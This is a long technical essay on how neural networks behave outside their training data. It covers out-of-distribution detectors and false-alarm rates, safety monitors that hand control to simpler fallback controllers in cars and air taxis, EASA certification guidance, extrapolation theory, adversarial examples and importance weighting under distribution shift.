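The cheapest detector uses a number that most classifiers already produce. A classifier computes a raw score s for each class and turns the scores into numbers that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

confidence in class i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a top confidence of 0.67, and scores of 10, 5 and 0 give 0.99. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector rejects the first input and accepts the second. But the formula cannot represent "none of these", because the confidences add up to 1 however strange the input is. Training also rewards high confidence on familiar inputs without rewarding low confidence elsewhere, and confidence can even rise far from the training data.

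Henzinger and colleagues plotted the confidences of a network trained on three types of clothing. Images of a fourth type mostly got confidences near 0 or 1, just as the familiar types did. Even confidence thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 worked poorly for recognising unfamiliar inputs when the network had been trained on only a few of the classes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the criticism to detectors that use internal values. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two. If a picture of an aeroplane has some of the features that indicate a cat, the network can label it a cat with high confidence and ordinary internal values. Li and colleagues saw no simple fix, because training never required the network to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both animals.

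Comparing several networks is closer to Lambert's redundancy. If their outputs for an input disagree, the system abstains. This works only if the networks make different mistakes. Ten networks trained on the same whole numbers may all output 0 at x = 1/2, but their agreement is no evidence that the correct output there is 0.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that sounds accurate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those but also rejects 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs:

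| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are genuine, so about 98% are false. The system falls back for about one input in 20, fifty times as often as it meets an unfamiliar one. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half the alarms genuine, but a stricter standard for raising an alarm usually makes the system miss more unfamiliar inputs.

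A system that receives many inputs a second can wait for several alarms in a row before falling back. If errors were independent, requiring three alarms would cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.01% and the detection rate from 95% to 86%. But successive video frames are nearly identical, so one false alarm will probably be followed by another, and the real reduction in false alarms is smaller.

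Whether it is acceptable for 98% of alarms to be false depends on the consequences of an alarm. A sleep monitor can leave a few seconds unscored for a clinician to check, but an air taxi that abandons one landing in 20 is hardly usable. People who receive the alarms may also soon learn to ignore them.

### Whether detection can be learned at all

Engineers usually have to build a detector from familiar inputs alone, because they can't collect examples of inputs they didn't foresee. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues worked out when this is possible. They call detection learnable if some training method, given enough familiar examples, produces a detector that performs as close to the best available one as required, for every allowed kind of unfamiliar input.

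They proved that this is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. To see why, suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half the inputs in use are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar ones all fall within one tenth of the interval, but nobody knows which. Someone who knew could reject that tenth and be wrong on only 5% of inputs. Any detector built without that knowledge accepts some share a of the familiar inputs and wrongly rejects the other 1 − a. Averaged over the ten possibilities, it also wrongly accepts a share a of the unfamiliar inputs. Each group makes up half the inputs, so the average error is (1 − a)/2 + a/2 = 50%, no better than tossing a coin. More training data can't help, because the familiar examples look the same in all ten cases.

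If familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, whether a model can learn to tell them apart depends on how many inputs are possible. If the number is finite, a flexible enough model can eventually train on every familiar input and reject everything else. If it is infinite, Fang and colleagues proved that a neural network of fixed size cannot learn detection in general. The finite result helps little with images, because no training set could cover all possible pictures.

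The theorem rules out a detector that works against every kind of unfamiliar input, but not detectors for particular kinds, such as pictures taken from too high or in poor light. An engineer who can name those kinds has the extra knowledge that is missing from the coin-tossing example.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Aviation engineers have a standard design for using a component that they can't prove safe. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard. This version pairs a complex function, such as a neural network, with a simple recovery function that engineers can check by conventional means. A safety monitor compares the complex function's outputs with limits set in advance. If an output goes past a limit, a switch hands control to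 the recovery function.

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at up to 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle, and the recovery function brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Braking takes 20²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 metres. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, in which the car can travel 2 metres, and the sensor may be wrong by 1 metre. The monitor must therefore hand control to the recovery function as soon as the measured distance falls below 36.3 metres. If the brakes respond immediately, the car always stops in time, however bad the learned controller is. The guarantee doesn't depend on recognising unfamiliar inputs, because the monitor checks the state of the car, not how the controller computed its actions.

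*Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* (Lan, 2023) automated part of this calculation. The method computes lower and upper bounds on a system's current state, allowing for disturbances and noisy sensors, and predicts the state one step ahead. Lan tested it in simulation on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a safe distance from the one in front.

A monitor on the output is much less useful when the output is a description of the world. Torens and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, used a neural network to look for people on an air taxi's landing site. If the network finds nobody, no simple rule can check that answer, since an empty site and a missed person produce the same output. They therefore added monitors for the network's inputs and flew the system on a drone, with dummies in place of people. They set one group of limits for the aircraft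 and a narrower one for the network:

| Condition | Aircraft | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |

The network's limits came from the available training data and engineering judgement. At greater heights, a person covers too few pixels, and at higher speeds the image may blur. Other monitors compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and edges with fixed limits and with the training images. The flight tests indicated that such monitoring can support performance and safety.

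These checks are easy to inspect, but they cover only the properties that somebody chose to measure. An unfamiliar object on the landing site, for example, may hardly change the brightness of the picture. The last 20 metres of every landing are also below the network's range, so the search for people has to finish before then, or something else has to take over.

The hardest part may be finding a fallback that is safe in every situation. An air taxi can abandon a landing and fly to another site, but only if it has enough power left. A car can brake, but stopping in a fast lane creates a new danger. Lambert's pilot is a fallback only while on duty and able to take control in time.

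### Operating domains in certification

Regulators use the term "operational design domain", which comes from the car industry, for the conditions a developer has designed a system to handle. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to recognise when it must return control to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must slow down and stop.

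The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain of its learned component, as in the two columns of limits for the air taxi. In the March 2024 issue of EASA's guidance, the operational design domain includes the "range and distribution" of each operating condition, and the range of one condition may depend on the value of another. Developers are to use this domain to select training data and to monitor data in operation. According to Torens and Gupta (2025), certification guidance requires supervision of the environmental conditions during operation.

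Including the distribution matters because a detector that examines one input at a time cannot detect a change in how often each kind of input occurs. If an air taxi starts to make nearly all its approaches at 50 metres, every image is still within the limits, but an error rate measured on a mixture of altitudes no longer applies. EASA's guidance gives inputs drifting away from the original assumptions as an example of what can be found in recorded flight data.

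Under the guidance, developers should also show that their evidence covers the whole domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, take this to mean proving that the domain has no critical gaps. The number of combinations to check then grows as it does in Armstrong's grid of tests. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define the two domains and trace one to the other.

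These texts are not yet binding rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the part of the EU's AI Act that includes the duty to use representative data. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes this as the first of two stages. In June 2026 EASA published a draft third issue of its guidance and opened it for comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to systems that operate with no human present. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed both documents as proposals.

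Under its 2024 guidance, EASA will initially accept learned components only outside the two most critical assurance levels for aircraft, which cover failures that could destroy an aircraft or cause serious or fatal injuries. The guidance applies only to models that stay frozen after approval.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting errors. Armstrong's network gives the correct output, 0, at x = 100, although its training inputs stopped at 5, so rejecting that input gains nothing. It is worse when a detector accepts an input whose output is wrong. When weight decay flattens a real but rare dip, the output there is badly wrong, but a density detector may well accept those inputs because they were in the training data. Henzinger and colleagues treat finding such errors as a separate task, which they call failure prediction.

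Detecting unfamiliar inputs may prevent only a small share of a model's errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 100,000 inputs, it makes 1,998 errors on familiar inputs and 40 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would prevent only those 40, about 2% of the total, and would also discard 60 correct answers. To reduce the number of errors, engineers would do better to improve the model or predict its failures directly.

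However, a test on held-out data measures only the 2% error rate in advance. It gives no information about the 40% rate or how large those 40 errors might be. A detector is useful because it identifies inputs to which the test results may not apply, even if the model would have answered many of them correctly.

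## What trained networks do between and beyond their training points

A detector that misses an unfamiliar input does little harm if the model's output there is reasonable. DeMers expected reasonable outputs from any network that starts with small weights and learns by gradient descent, the usual method of training in small steps, and challenged Armstrong to produce a wild value that way: "You are going to have to show me how to do it." Fahlman replied the next day that some training sets force the network to produce such values. Later work supports DeMers for some kinds of data and Fahlman for others.

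### Why training seldom invents an excursion

Since training corrects errors only on the examples, the output at every other input changes as a side effect. Pedro Domingos showed in 2020 how to add up these side effects. For squared error, the formula is

change in f(x) = −(1/N) × Σ ∫ K(x, x_n) × 2(f(x_n) − y_n) dt

where the sum runs over the N examples, the integral runs over the training time t, and y_n is the correct output for x_n. K measures how similarly two inputs depend on the parameters. To calculate it, take each parameter's effect on f(x), multiply by its effect on f(x_n), and add up the products. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the result to common training methods that use random batches of examples, provided the network's units are smooth, as sigmoids are.

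Suppose a network initially outputs almost exactly 0 everywhere. On Armstrong's whole numbers, its only noticeable errors are 0.0018 at x = 0 and x = 1. While the weights are small, the parameters affect f(0) and f(1/2) almost equally, so correcting the error at 0 also moves the output at 1/2 by about 0.0018. To move it by 40, K(0, 1/2) would have to be about 22,000 times K(0, 0). This is not a proof, because K changes during training, but the errors that drive the change vanish once the network has corrected them.

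### When the data force one

Fahlman's forced excursion depends on the shape of the sigmoid. Far below its midpoint, a sigmoid grows by the same factor with each equal step to the right. Suppose the correct outputs are 0.01, 0.1 and 1 at x = −4, −3 and −2, and the same values in reverse order at x = 2, 3 and 4. A network with two sigmoid units can match all six to within 0.002 by using the low tails of the sigmoids, where the output grows tenfold per step. But its output then keeps rising past x = −2 and reaches about 25 at x = 0. Fahlman explained that a network with four units can instead use two of them to climb to a plateau and the other two to come back down.

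Armstrong agreed with most of this and thought that extra training points would settle whether a peak belonged there. Armstrong worried more about a forced excursion that nobody wanted or could test for, and also suspected that a network with many layers could behave wildly even with small weights, with the straight parts of the sigmoids "all lining up". Image classifiers later showed something similar.

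### The fit with the smallest weights

Many networks can fit the same examples exactly, and a very small amount of weight decay makes training favour the one with the smallest weights. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, worked out what this fit looks like for a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, plus a straight-line term. A unit with input weight w and output weight a puts a bend in the graph, where the slope changes by |aw|. Doubling w and halving a leaves the size of the bend unchanged. For a given bend, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when |a| = |w|, and it then equals 2|aw|. The network with the smallest weights is therefore one whose graph has the least total change in slope.

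Joining Armstrong's whole-number data points with straight lines requires a total change in slope of about 0.007, while the ReLU version of the dip requires 320. By Hanin's theorem, the output of the network with the smallest weights lies between −0.0027 and −0.0018 at x = 1/2. Its graph may sag below the line joining the two neighbouring data points, but not below the extensions of the lines on either side. The output could still fall outside Armstrong's tolerance of 0.002, but by less than 0.001, compared with 40 for the dip.

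Hanin also proved that such a fit is never steeper than the steepest part of the true function. If the true function's slope is at most L and there are m evenly spaced examples between 0 and 1, the error is at most 2L/m everywhere. If L is 1, 100 examples keep the error to at most 0.02. If the true function contains Armstrong's dip, L is 400 and the same examples only guarantee an error of at most 8. The guarantee depends on knowing how steep the true function can be. Hanin considered it plausible that gradient descent with fading weight decay finds these fits, but left the proof as an open problem.

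Noise in the examples can make even the smallest-weight fit spike. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, also penalised the units' added constants, which leaves only one best fit. Take these six examples:

| x | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The graph has to rise with a slope of 100 between x = 0.10 and x = 0.11, and fall equally steeply between x = 0.21 and x = 0.22. The best fit extends both steep lines until they meet at a height of 6 at x = 0.16, which takes one fewer bend than a plateau would. If the points in each close pair were 0.001 apart, with the same gap between the pairs, the peak would reach 51. This is a modern form of Fahlman's forced excursion, and here the method that favours small weights produces the peak instead of the plateau.

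Joshi and colleagues proved that with noisy outputs at random inputs, the average squared error of this fit grows without limit as the number of examples increases. This is DeMers's preferred measure, and it grows because squaring gives a few tall spikes so much weight. The average absolute error usually stays within a fixed multiple of the noise. Both errors stay moderate when the inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid. The result applies to networks that fit the noise exactly, and balancing the fit against the size of the weights avoids the problem.

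Ordinary training may not produce a single smooth curve either. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained 100 small ReLU classifiers, each from a different random start, on only two inputs, 0 and 1. All 100 got both inputs right, but their predictions between 0 and 1 varied widely. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made the predictions in the gap much more alike. Armstrong's engineers could also have trained on slightly shifted whole numbers, if they knew that the correct output changes little over such a shift.

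### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that image classifiers could give wrong answers on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to see the change. These networks had been trained on ordinary data with ordinary methods. The result is strong evidence against assuming that a trained network is smooth in every direction.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that many tiny effects can add up to a large one. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each pixel by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score adds 3,072 × 0.1/255, or 1.2. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.02. Random tests will almost never come close to the worst change, but someone who knows the weights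 can calculate it at once. Changing one pixel this much barely moves the score, but changing all of them together can move it a lot, much as Armstrong suspected for layers.

Later researchers found single changes that fool a network on many images, and altered objects that pass as legitimate ones. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) reviews this work. But adversarial examples hardly affect the average error that DeMers wanted to keep low, because random noise seldom produces them. They matter when somebody is attacking the system, or when the system must meet a requirement for every input in a region.

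### Accurate networks that are still unstable

Bastounis and colleagues proved that a network can be accurate on test data and still be widely unstable. Their theorem covers networks with at least two inputs, ReLU-like hidden units and a final unit that outputs 0 or 1. For infinitely many data distributions, there is such a network that makes no errors on the training or test data, yet for nearly half of the examples, a tiny change to the input changes its answer. With 10,000 examples, the probability that at least 48% are unstable in this way is above 99.9%.

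Suppose a network outputs 1 inside or on the surface of an n-dimensional cube, and 0 outside it. Every example whose correct answer is 1 sits exactly on a corner, so the network gets them all right. A small random nudge keeps an example inside the cube only if it points inwards along all n axes, which has a probability of 1/2^n. With ten inputs, an average of 1,023 out of 1,024 nudges change the output from 1 to 0. A slightly larger cube would make the network stable as well as accurate.

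The theorem guarantees that a stable network with the same architecture exists, and its weights can be almost identical to those of the unstable one. Both have zero error, so minimising the error does not favour the stable one. Limiting the slope before the final unit does not help, because that unit turns even a tiny crossing of the boundary into a jump from 0 to 1. Training on slightly altered copies of the examples might help, but with many inputs there are too many directions to check.

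Like Armstrong's example, this theorem shows that a bad network can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce one. The distributions are also special, since they place data right on the network's decision boundary. The evidence that ordinary training produces fragile networks comes from the adversarial examples.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Outside the range of the examples, the type of unit matters more than the data. Suppose the input to a ReLU network moves along a ray from the origin, so that it equals t × v for a fixed direction v, with t growing from 0. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b receives t(w·v) + b, which is a straight line in t and crosses zero at most once. After the last such crossing, every unit in that layer is permanently on or off, so its output is a straight line in t. The same argument then applies to each later layer, so far enough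 along any ray, the network's output is a straight line in t.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequences with networks that learn x² from inputs between −3 and 3. At x = 3 the correct output is 9 and the slope is 6, so a good ReLU fit continues as roughly 9 + 6(x − 3), or 6x − 9. This gives 51 instead of 100 at x = 10, and 591 instead of 10,000 at x = 100. Increasing the number of training examples within the range from 5 to 150 cut the error there from 0.399 to 0.052, because training put the bends in better places, but the last piece still continues as a straight line beyond x = 3.

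Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other. Rocha and colleagues found that a network of these units usually grows in both directions, because training produces some units that grow each way. Their 64-unit network gave about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, while the correct output at both points is 40,000.

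The argument about rays doesn't establish how soon the straight line begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks of many depths and widths on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation, so the predictions had become almost straight close to the data. The paper also proves that the slope approaches its final value at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray. The proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared error, in the idealised case of infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps.

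Under the same conditions, a network can learn a linear function everywhere, provided the examples cover every direction from the origin. With d inputs, 2d examples are enough if one lies in each of d perpendicular directions and another lies opposite each of these. In experiments, extrapolation got much worse when some inputs were always positive or always the same in the training examples. Xu and colleagues compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

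"How Neural Networks Extrapolate" concluded that a network extrapolates a nonlinear task well when its designer builds the right nonlinear step into it, leaving only a linear part to learn. For example, it found that graph networks, which pass information between linked points such as towns on a road map, could find shortest paths on larger maps than those in training if their design suited the task.

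### Levelling off

The output of a tanh unit follows an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. As the input moves far from the data, each unit in the first layer approaches a fixed value, so the later layers receive nearly fixed inputs and the network's output levels off. Sigmoid networks, including Armstrong's, behave the same way.

For Choy's cosine, Armstrong hoped at best for a constant output beyond the data, equal to the value at the edge, but the constant can be quite different. In the x² experiment, the value at the edge was 9, but a sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because units that were still changing at the edge kept changing for some distance beyond it.

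Whether levelling off is better than a straight line depends on the true function. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) tested both on the slow settling of soil under a load, which follows a curve that gradually flattens. Three networks learned the first two years with a typical error of 2 to 3 millimetres, then predicted up to year ten. The ReLU network's prediction kept growing, and its typical error reached 104 millimetres. The tanh and sigmoid networks levelled off too early and were wrong by 32 millimetres. Their bounded units happened to suit a process that levels off, but they had not learned from the first two years where it would stop.

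### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the outputs of large networks with many inputs tend to drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a network trained to minimise squared error, this is the average of the training outputs. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each label in the training data, so a network trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs would drift towards 50% for each.

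"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports tests of image and text networks on eight datasets, using three error measures. The unfamiliar inputs included rotated digits, noisy photographs, and sketches of objects that the network had seen only in photographs. A small separate model was trained to tell each set of inputs apart from the training data, as a measure of how unfamiliar the set was. The more easily it could do so, the closer the main network's outputs came to a constant, the single output that minimises average error on the training data.

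Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. Training makes the weights respond strongly to a few patterns that are common in the data. Unfamiliar inputs contain less of these patterns, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the network's constant terms. They proved a version of this explanation for simplified ReLU networks. Adversarial inputs were an exception. This fits, because attackers look for changes that the weights respond to strongly.

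A designer can use the drift to make a network cautious. Suppose a network predicts the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for a blind guess is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4), or −3.5. A network that reverts to the constant therefore abstains, because it predicts −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining. This gives Lambert's unclassified inputs without a separate detector. However, Kang and colleagues could not yet specify when the drift occurs or how far it goes, so it offers no guarantee.

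### One window, many continuations

Better training cannot fix extrapolation if the examples fit two laws that differ elsewhere. Identifiability is the question of whether the data determine which law is right. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, studied it with sin x and a polynomial that imitates it, called the degree-9 Taylor polynomial:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

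Between −π and π, the polynomial differs from the sine by at most 0.007. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

The models were trained on inputs from −π to π and tested on inputs from π to 3π. The errors below are average absolute errors as a percentage of the average absolute value of the correct outputs, so a model that always output 0 would have an error of 100%. TabPFN is a large pretrained model for tables, and TimesFM is one for time series.

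| Model, with data from sin x | Error beyond π, given x | Error beyond π, given sin x and cos x |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

Inside the training range, the tanh network's error was 0.3% with either kind of input. Beyond it, the version that received only x did worse than a constant prediction of 0. When the data came from the polynomial instead, the x-only version's error beyond π was 154.3% against the sine and 100.5% against the polynomial, so it followed neither. The other version extrapolated well, as expected, because one of its inputs was the answer. Since both versions were equally accurate inside the range, that accuracy could not be used to predict which would extrapolate.

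Aguilar and colleagues also proved a limit on what any test inside the range can achieve. Suppose n noisy examples come from one of two laws. The typical gap between the laws inside the range is ε, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. Then for at least one of the laws, the probability of identifying it correctly is at most

Φ(√n × ε / (2σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With 1,000 examples and noise of 0.1, the limit is about 59%, little better than tossing a coin. With enough data or little enough noise, the limit no longer rules anything out. The experiment in the table had no noise, so the theorem does not explain the tanh network's failure there. In principle the data identified the sine exactly, but training stopped at a close approximation.

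Examples from just outside the training range are far more informative than examples from within it. One unit beyond π, the sine and the polynomial differ by about 0.14, which is 20 times their largest difference inside the range. In 300 trials, Aguilar and colleagues chose among four kinds of input features, including the correct sine and cosine. Testing the candidates on a strip just past the training range picked the correct features every time, while the usual method of holding out examples from within the range picked them 81% of the time.

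The same problem arises with real data. A network trained on planets that orbit close to their stars predicted the orbital periods of more distant planets with an error of 79%. Kepler's third law relates a planet's period to the size of its orbit and the mass of its star, and this relationship is linear on logarithmic scales. A linear fit on those scales had an error of 3.8%. A neural network with the same logarithmic inputs still had an error of 60.9%, so the right inputs are not enough if the model can't continue the pattern beyond its training data.

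A model with a slightly wrong built-in assumption can have a lower error inside the training range than one with the right assumption, but a much higher error outside it. In a test on repeating patterns, features with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.004 inside the training range, half that of the correct features. Outside the range, their error was 0.258, about 30 times that of the correct features.

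*Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos with random-feature Hamiltonian neural networks* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in physics. Networks trained on a mechanical system's motion at some settings had to predict its transition to chaos at others. The researchers refitted the last layer of networks with nine different designs. A minority of these networks then recovered the transition, but no measurement inside the training range showed in advance which ones would.

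### Exactness

Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its data only when it computes the same structure as the process that produced the data. A ReLU network can learn |x| from a bounded range and extend it beyond that range almost without error, because |x| consists of two straight lines. For this to work, the network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the examples must show all the function's parts. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the examples show only three, it won't produce the other forty-seven.

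Whether a network can represent the true function exactly explains its successes as well as its failures beyond the training range. It needs an exact match to be right at any distance, but not if the user can accept some error. For example, Rocha and colleagues found that their GELU network tracked x² fairly well between −6 and 6, twice the training range, although it can't represent x² exactly. A sigmoid network may also stay close to a function that levels off. Over a short distance, a known limit on how fast the true function can bend may be enough to keep the error acceptable.

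### Why the findings differ

Xu and colleagues found that networks' outputs continue indefinitely in straight lines beyond the training data, while Kang and colleagues found that they tend towards a constant. Architecture partly explains the difference. Xu and colleagues studied plain networks whose outputs have no limits. Many image and text networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signal to a standard size, and a classifier's softmax output can't grow past 1. The measure of error determines which constant the network tends towards.

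A network's response to an unfamiliar input also depends on how that input differs from the training data. Moving along a ray makes the input larger without changing its direction. Rotating a digit or replacing a photograph with a sketch changes the pattern, while every pixel stays between black and white. The same network's output can grow in one direction and stay constant in another. For example, suppose a network outputs 3 + 2 × ReLU(x₁), and all its training inputs had x₂ = 0. Its output is 23 at (10, 0) and keeps growing as x₁ grows, but it is 3 at (0, 10) and stays at 3 however large x₂ becomes.

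None of these behaviours gives the right answer in general. For x² learned between −3 and 3, the average training output is 3, so a network that reverted to that constant would be wrong by 97 at x = 10, compared with 49 for the straight line. But a wrong value near the average is often safer than one that grows without limit, though Rocha and colleagues point out that it can be harder to notice.

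The results between training points differ for similar reasons. Hanin's reassuring theorem applies to networks with one input variable and exact data. Joshi and colleagues add noise, and the adversarial examples involve thousands of input variables and a deliberate search for the worst case. DeMers's expectation holds up well for Armstrong's own data, but not for every trained network.

### What would settle the matter

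DeMers and Armstrong disagree partly about how often ordinary training produces excursions. Researchers could now measure this for small networks by training thousands of them from ordinary starting weights, then using an exact verifier to find each network's highest and lowest outputs between the training points. For larger networks, the most useful result would be a proof that gradient descent ends close to the smallest-weight fit when the network has many layers and many inputs, together with a limit on how steep that fit can be.

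Researchers could study behaviour beyond the training data by varying one factor at a time in tests of a single network: the type of unit, the normalisation layers, the measure of error, and whether the inputs grow in size or change in pattern. This would show which of these factors causes the reversion to a constant, and whether designers can rely on that reversion.

An engineer cannot learn from such experiments how the true function continues outside the range of the data. This requires examples from beyond that range, or a law, such as Kepler's, that other evidence already supports.

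## Whether reweighting or more varied data can repair an unrepresentative sample

New examples from outside the training range can be expensive, so engineers often first try to make better use of the examples they have. In July 1992, Lindh and a fellow student were training a network to predict the next day's oven temperature at the Swedish smelter. Lindh asked the newsgroup whether they should remove some of the many records near the average temperature to get a more even spread, or train on everything.

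Armstrong told the students to define the function they wanted before worrying about training. They could also use Armstrong's boxes for training, by condensing the records in each box into a single example. Every box then counts equally, however many records it holds. Whether this helps depends on how new inputs will differ from the old records.

### Changes in inputs, outputs and the relation between them

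In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency, but the right output for each input stays the same. For example, the smelter's oven may run hot more often but respond to its daily dose of aluminium fluoride as before. In label shift, the outputs change in frequency, but the inputs that go with each output look the same as before, as when a disease spreads without any change in its symptoms. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outputs changes. If a new supplier's fluoride is weaker, the same dose leads to a different temperature, and reweighting the old records can't recover the new relation.

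At the smelter, temperature is both an input (recent readings) and the output (tomorrow's reading), so the students could thin their records by how common the inputs are or by how common the output is. Suppose that on 100 days with identical inputs, the next day's temperature was 960 degrees 90 times and 980 degrees 10 times. A network that minimises squared error should predict the average, 962. If the students thin by input, they drop these records at random, and the average stays near 962. If they thin by output and drop eight out of every nine 960s, ten of each reading remain and the network learns to predict 970. That prediction is right only if 980 is about to become as common as 960.

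### Importance weighting

Importance weighting keeps all the records but makes some count for more. The average error in use is the sum of error(x) × p_use(x) over all inputs x, where p_use(x) is the probability of x in use. Multiplying and dividing by p_train(x), its probability in training, gives

average error in use = Σ error(x) × w(x) × p_train(x), where w(x) = p_use(x)/p_train(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each error multiplied by the weight w(x), so engineers can estimate the error in use from training examples, or train a model to minimise that estimate. The derivation assumes covariate shift. For label shift, the weight is the same ratio calculated for the outputs instead of the inputs.

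Suppose 90% of the training data come from condition A, where a model is wrong 2% of the time, and 10% from condition B, where it is wrong 12% of the time. Its error rate on this mix is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. If use is half A and half B, the rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%, although the model is no worse in either condition. Reweighting multiplies each example by its condition's share of use divided by its share of the data, which is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. In 1,000 held-out examples with the same mix as the training data, we would expect 18 errors in A and 12 in B, so the weighted estimate is (18 × 0.56 + 12 × 5)/1,000, or 7%.

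The estimate now depends mostly on the 100 examples from B. A common rule of thumb, which *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) applies to prediction ranges, measures the loss by an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the 1,000 examples this is 1,000²/2,778, or 360. Discarding examples from A until it is the same size as B would leave only 200, so weighting makes better use of the data. But the rule gives too high a figure here, because it ignores that most of the weighted errors come from B. The standard error of the 7% estimate is about 1.7 percentage points, the same as about 220 fresh examples from the conditions of use would give.

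Engineers seldom know the weights in advance, but they can estimate them without knowing the correct output for any input. They train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. In condition B, a perfect classifier gives a probability of 5/6 that an input is new and 1/6 that it is old, so the weight is the ratio of the two, 5.

### Where there are no examples to reweight

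If an input occurs in use but never in training, p_train(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. The estimate becomes unreliable well before p_train(x) reaches zero. If only one training example in 10,000 comes from B, but half the inputs in use still do, that example has a weight of 5,000, and the effective sample size of all 10,000 is about 4.

Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, distinguish shifts with a bounded weight from shifts to inputs outside the training support. When the weight is bounded, the formula implies that the average error in use is at most the largest weight times the average error in training. For conditions A and B, this limit is 5 × 3% = 15%. Outside the support, no such limit exists without further assumptions about the function.

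*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that assuming covariate shift is not enough to ensure that a model will do well on later inputs. In one of its examples, training inputs and later inputs alternate along a line, like the whole numbers and the halves between them in Armstrong's network. The right output is 0 for every training input and 1 for every later one. This counts as covariate shift because no input belongs to both sets, so the right output for a given input never changes. Yet a model that learns from the training data is wrong on nearly every later input. Giving each later input a tiny probability of appearing in training would not change the outcome.

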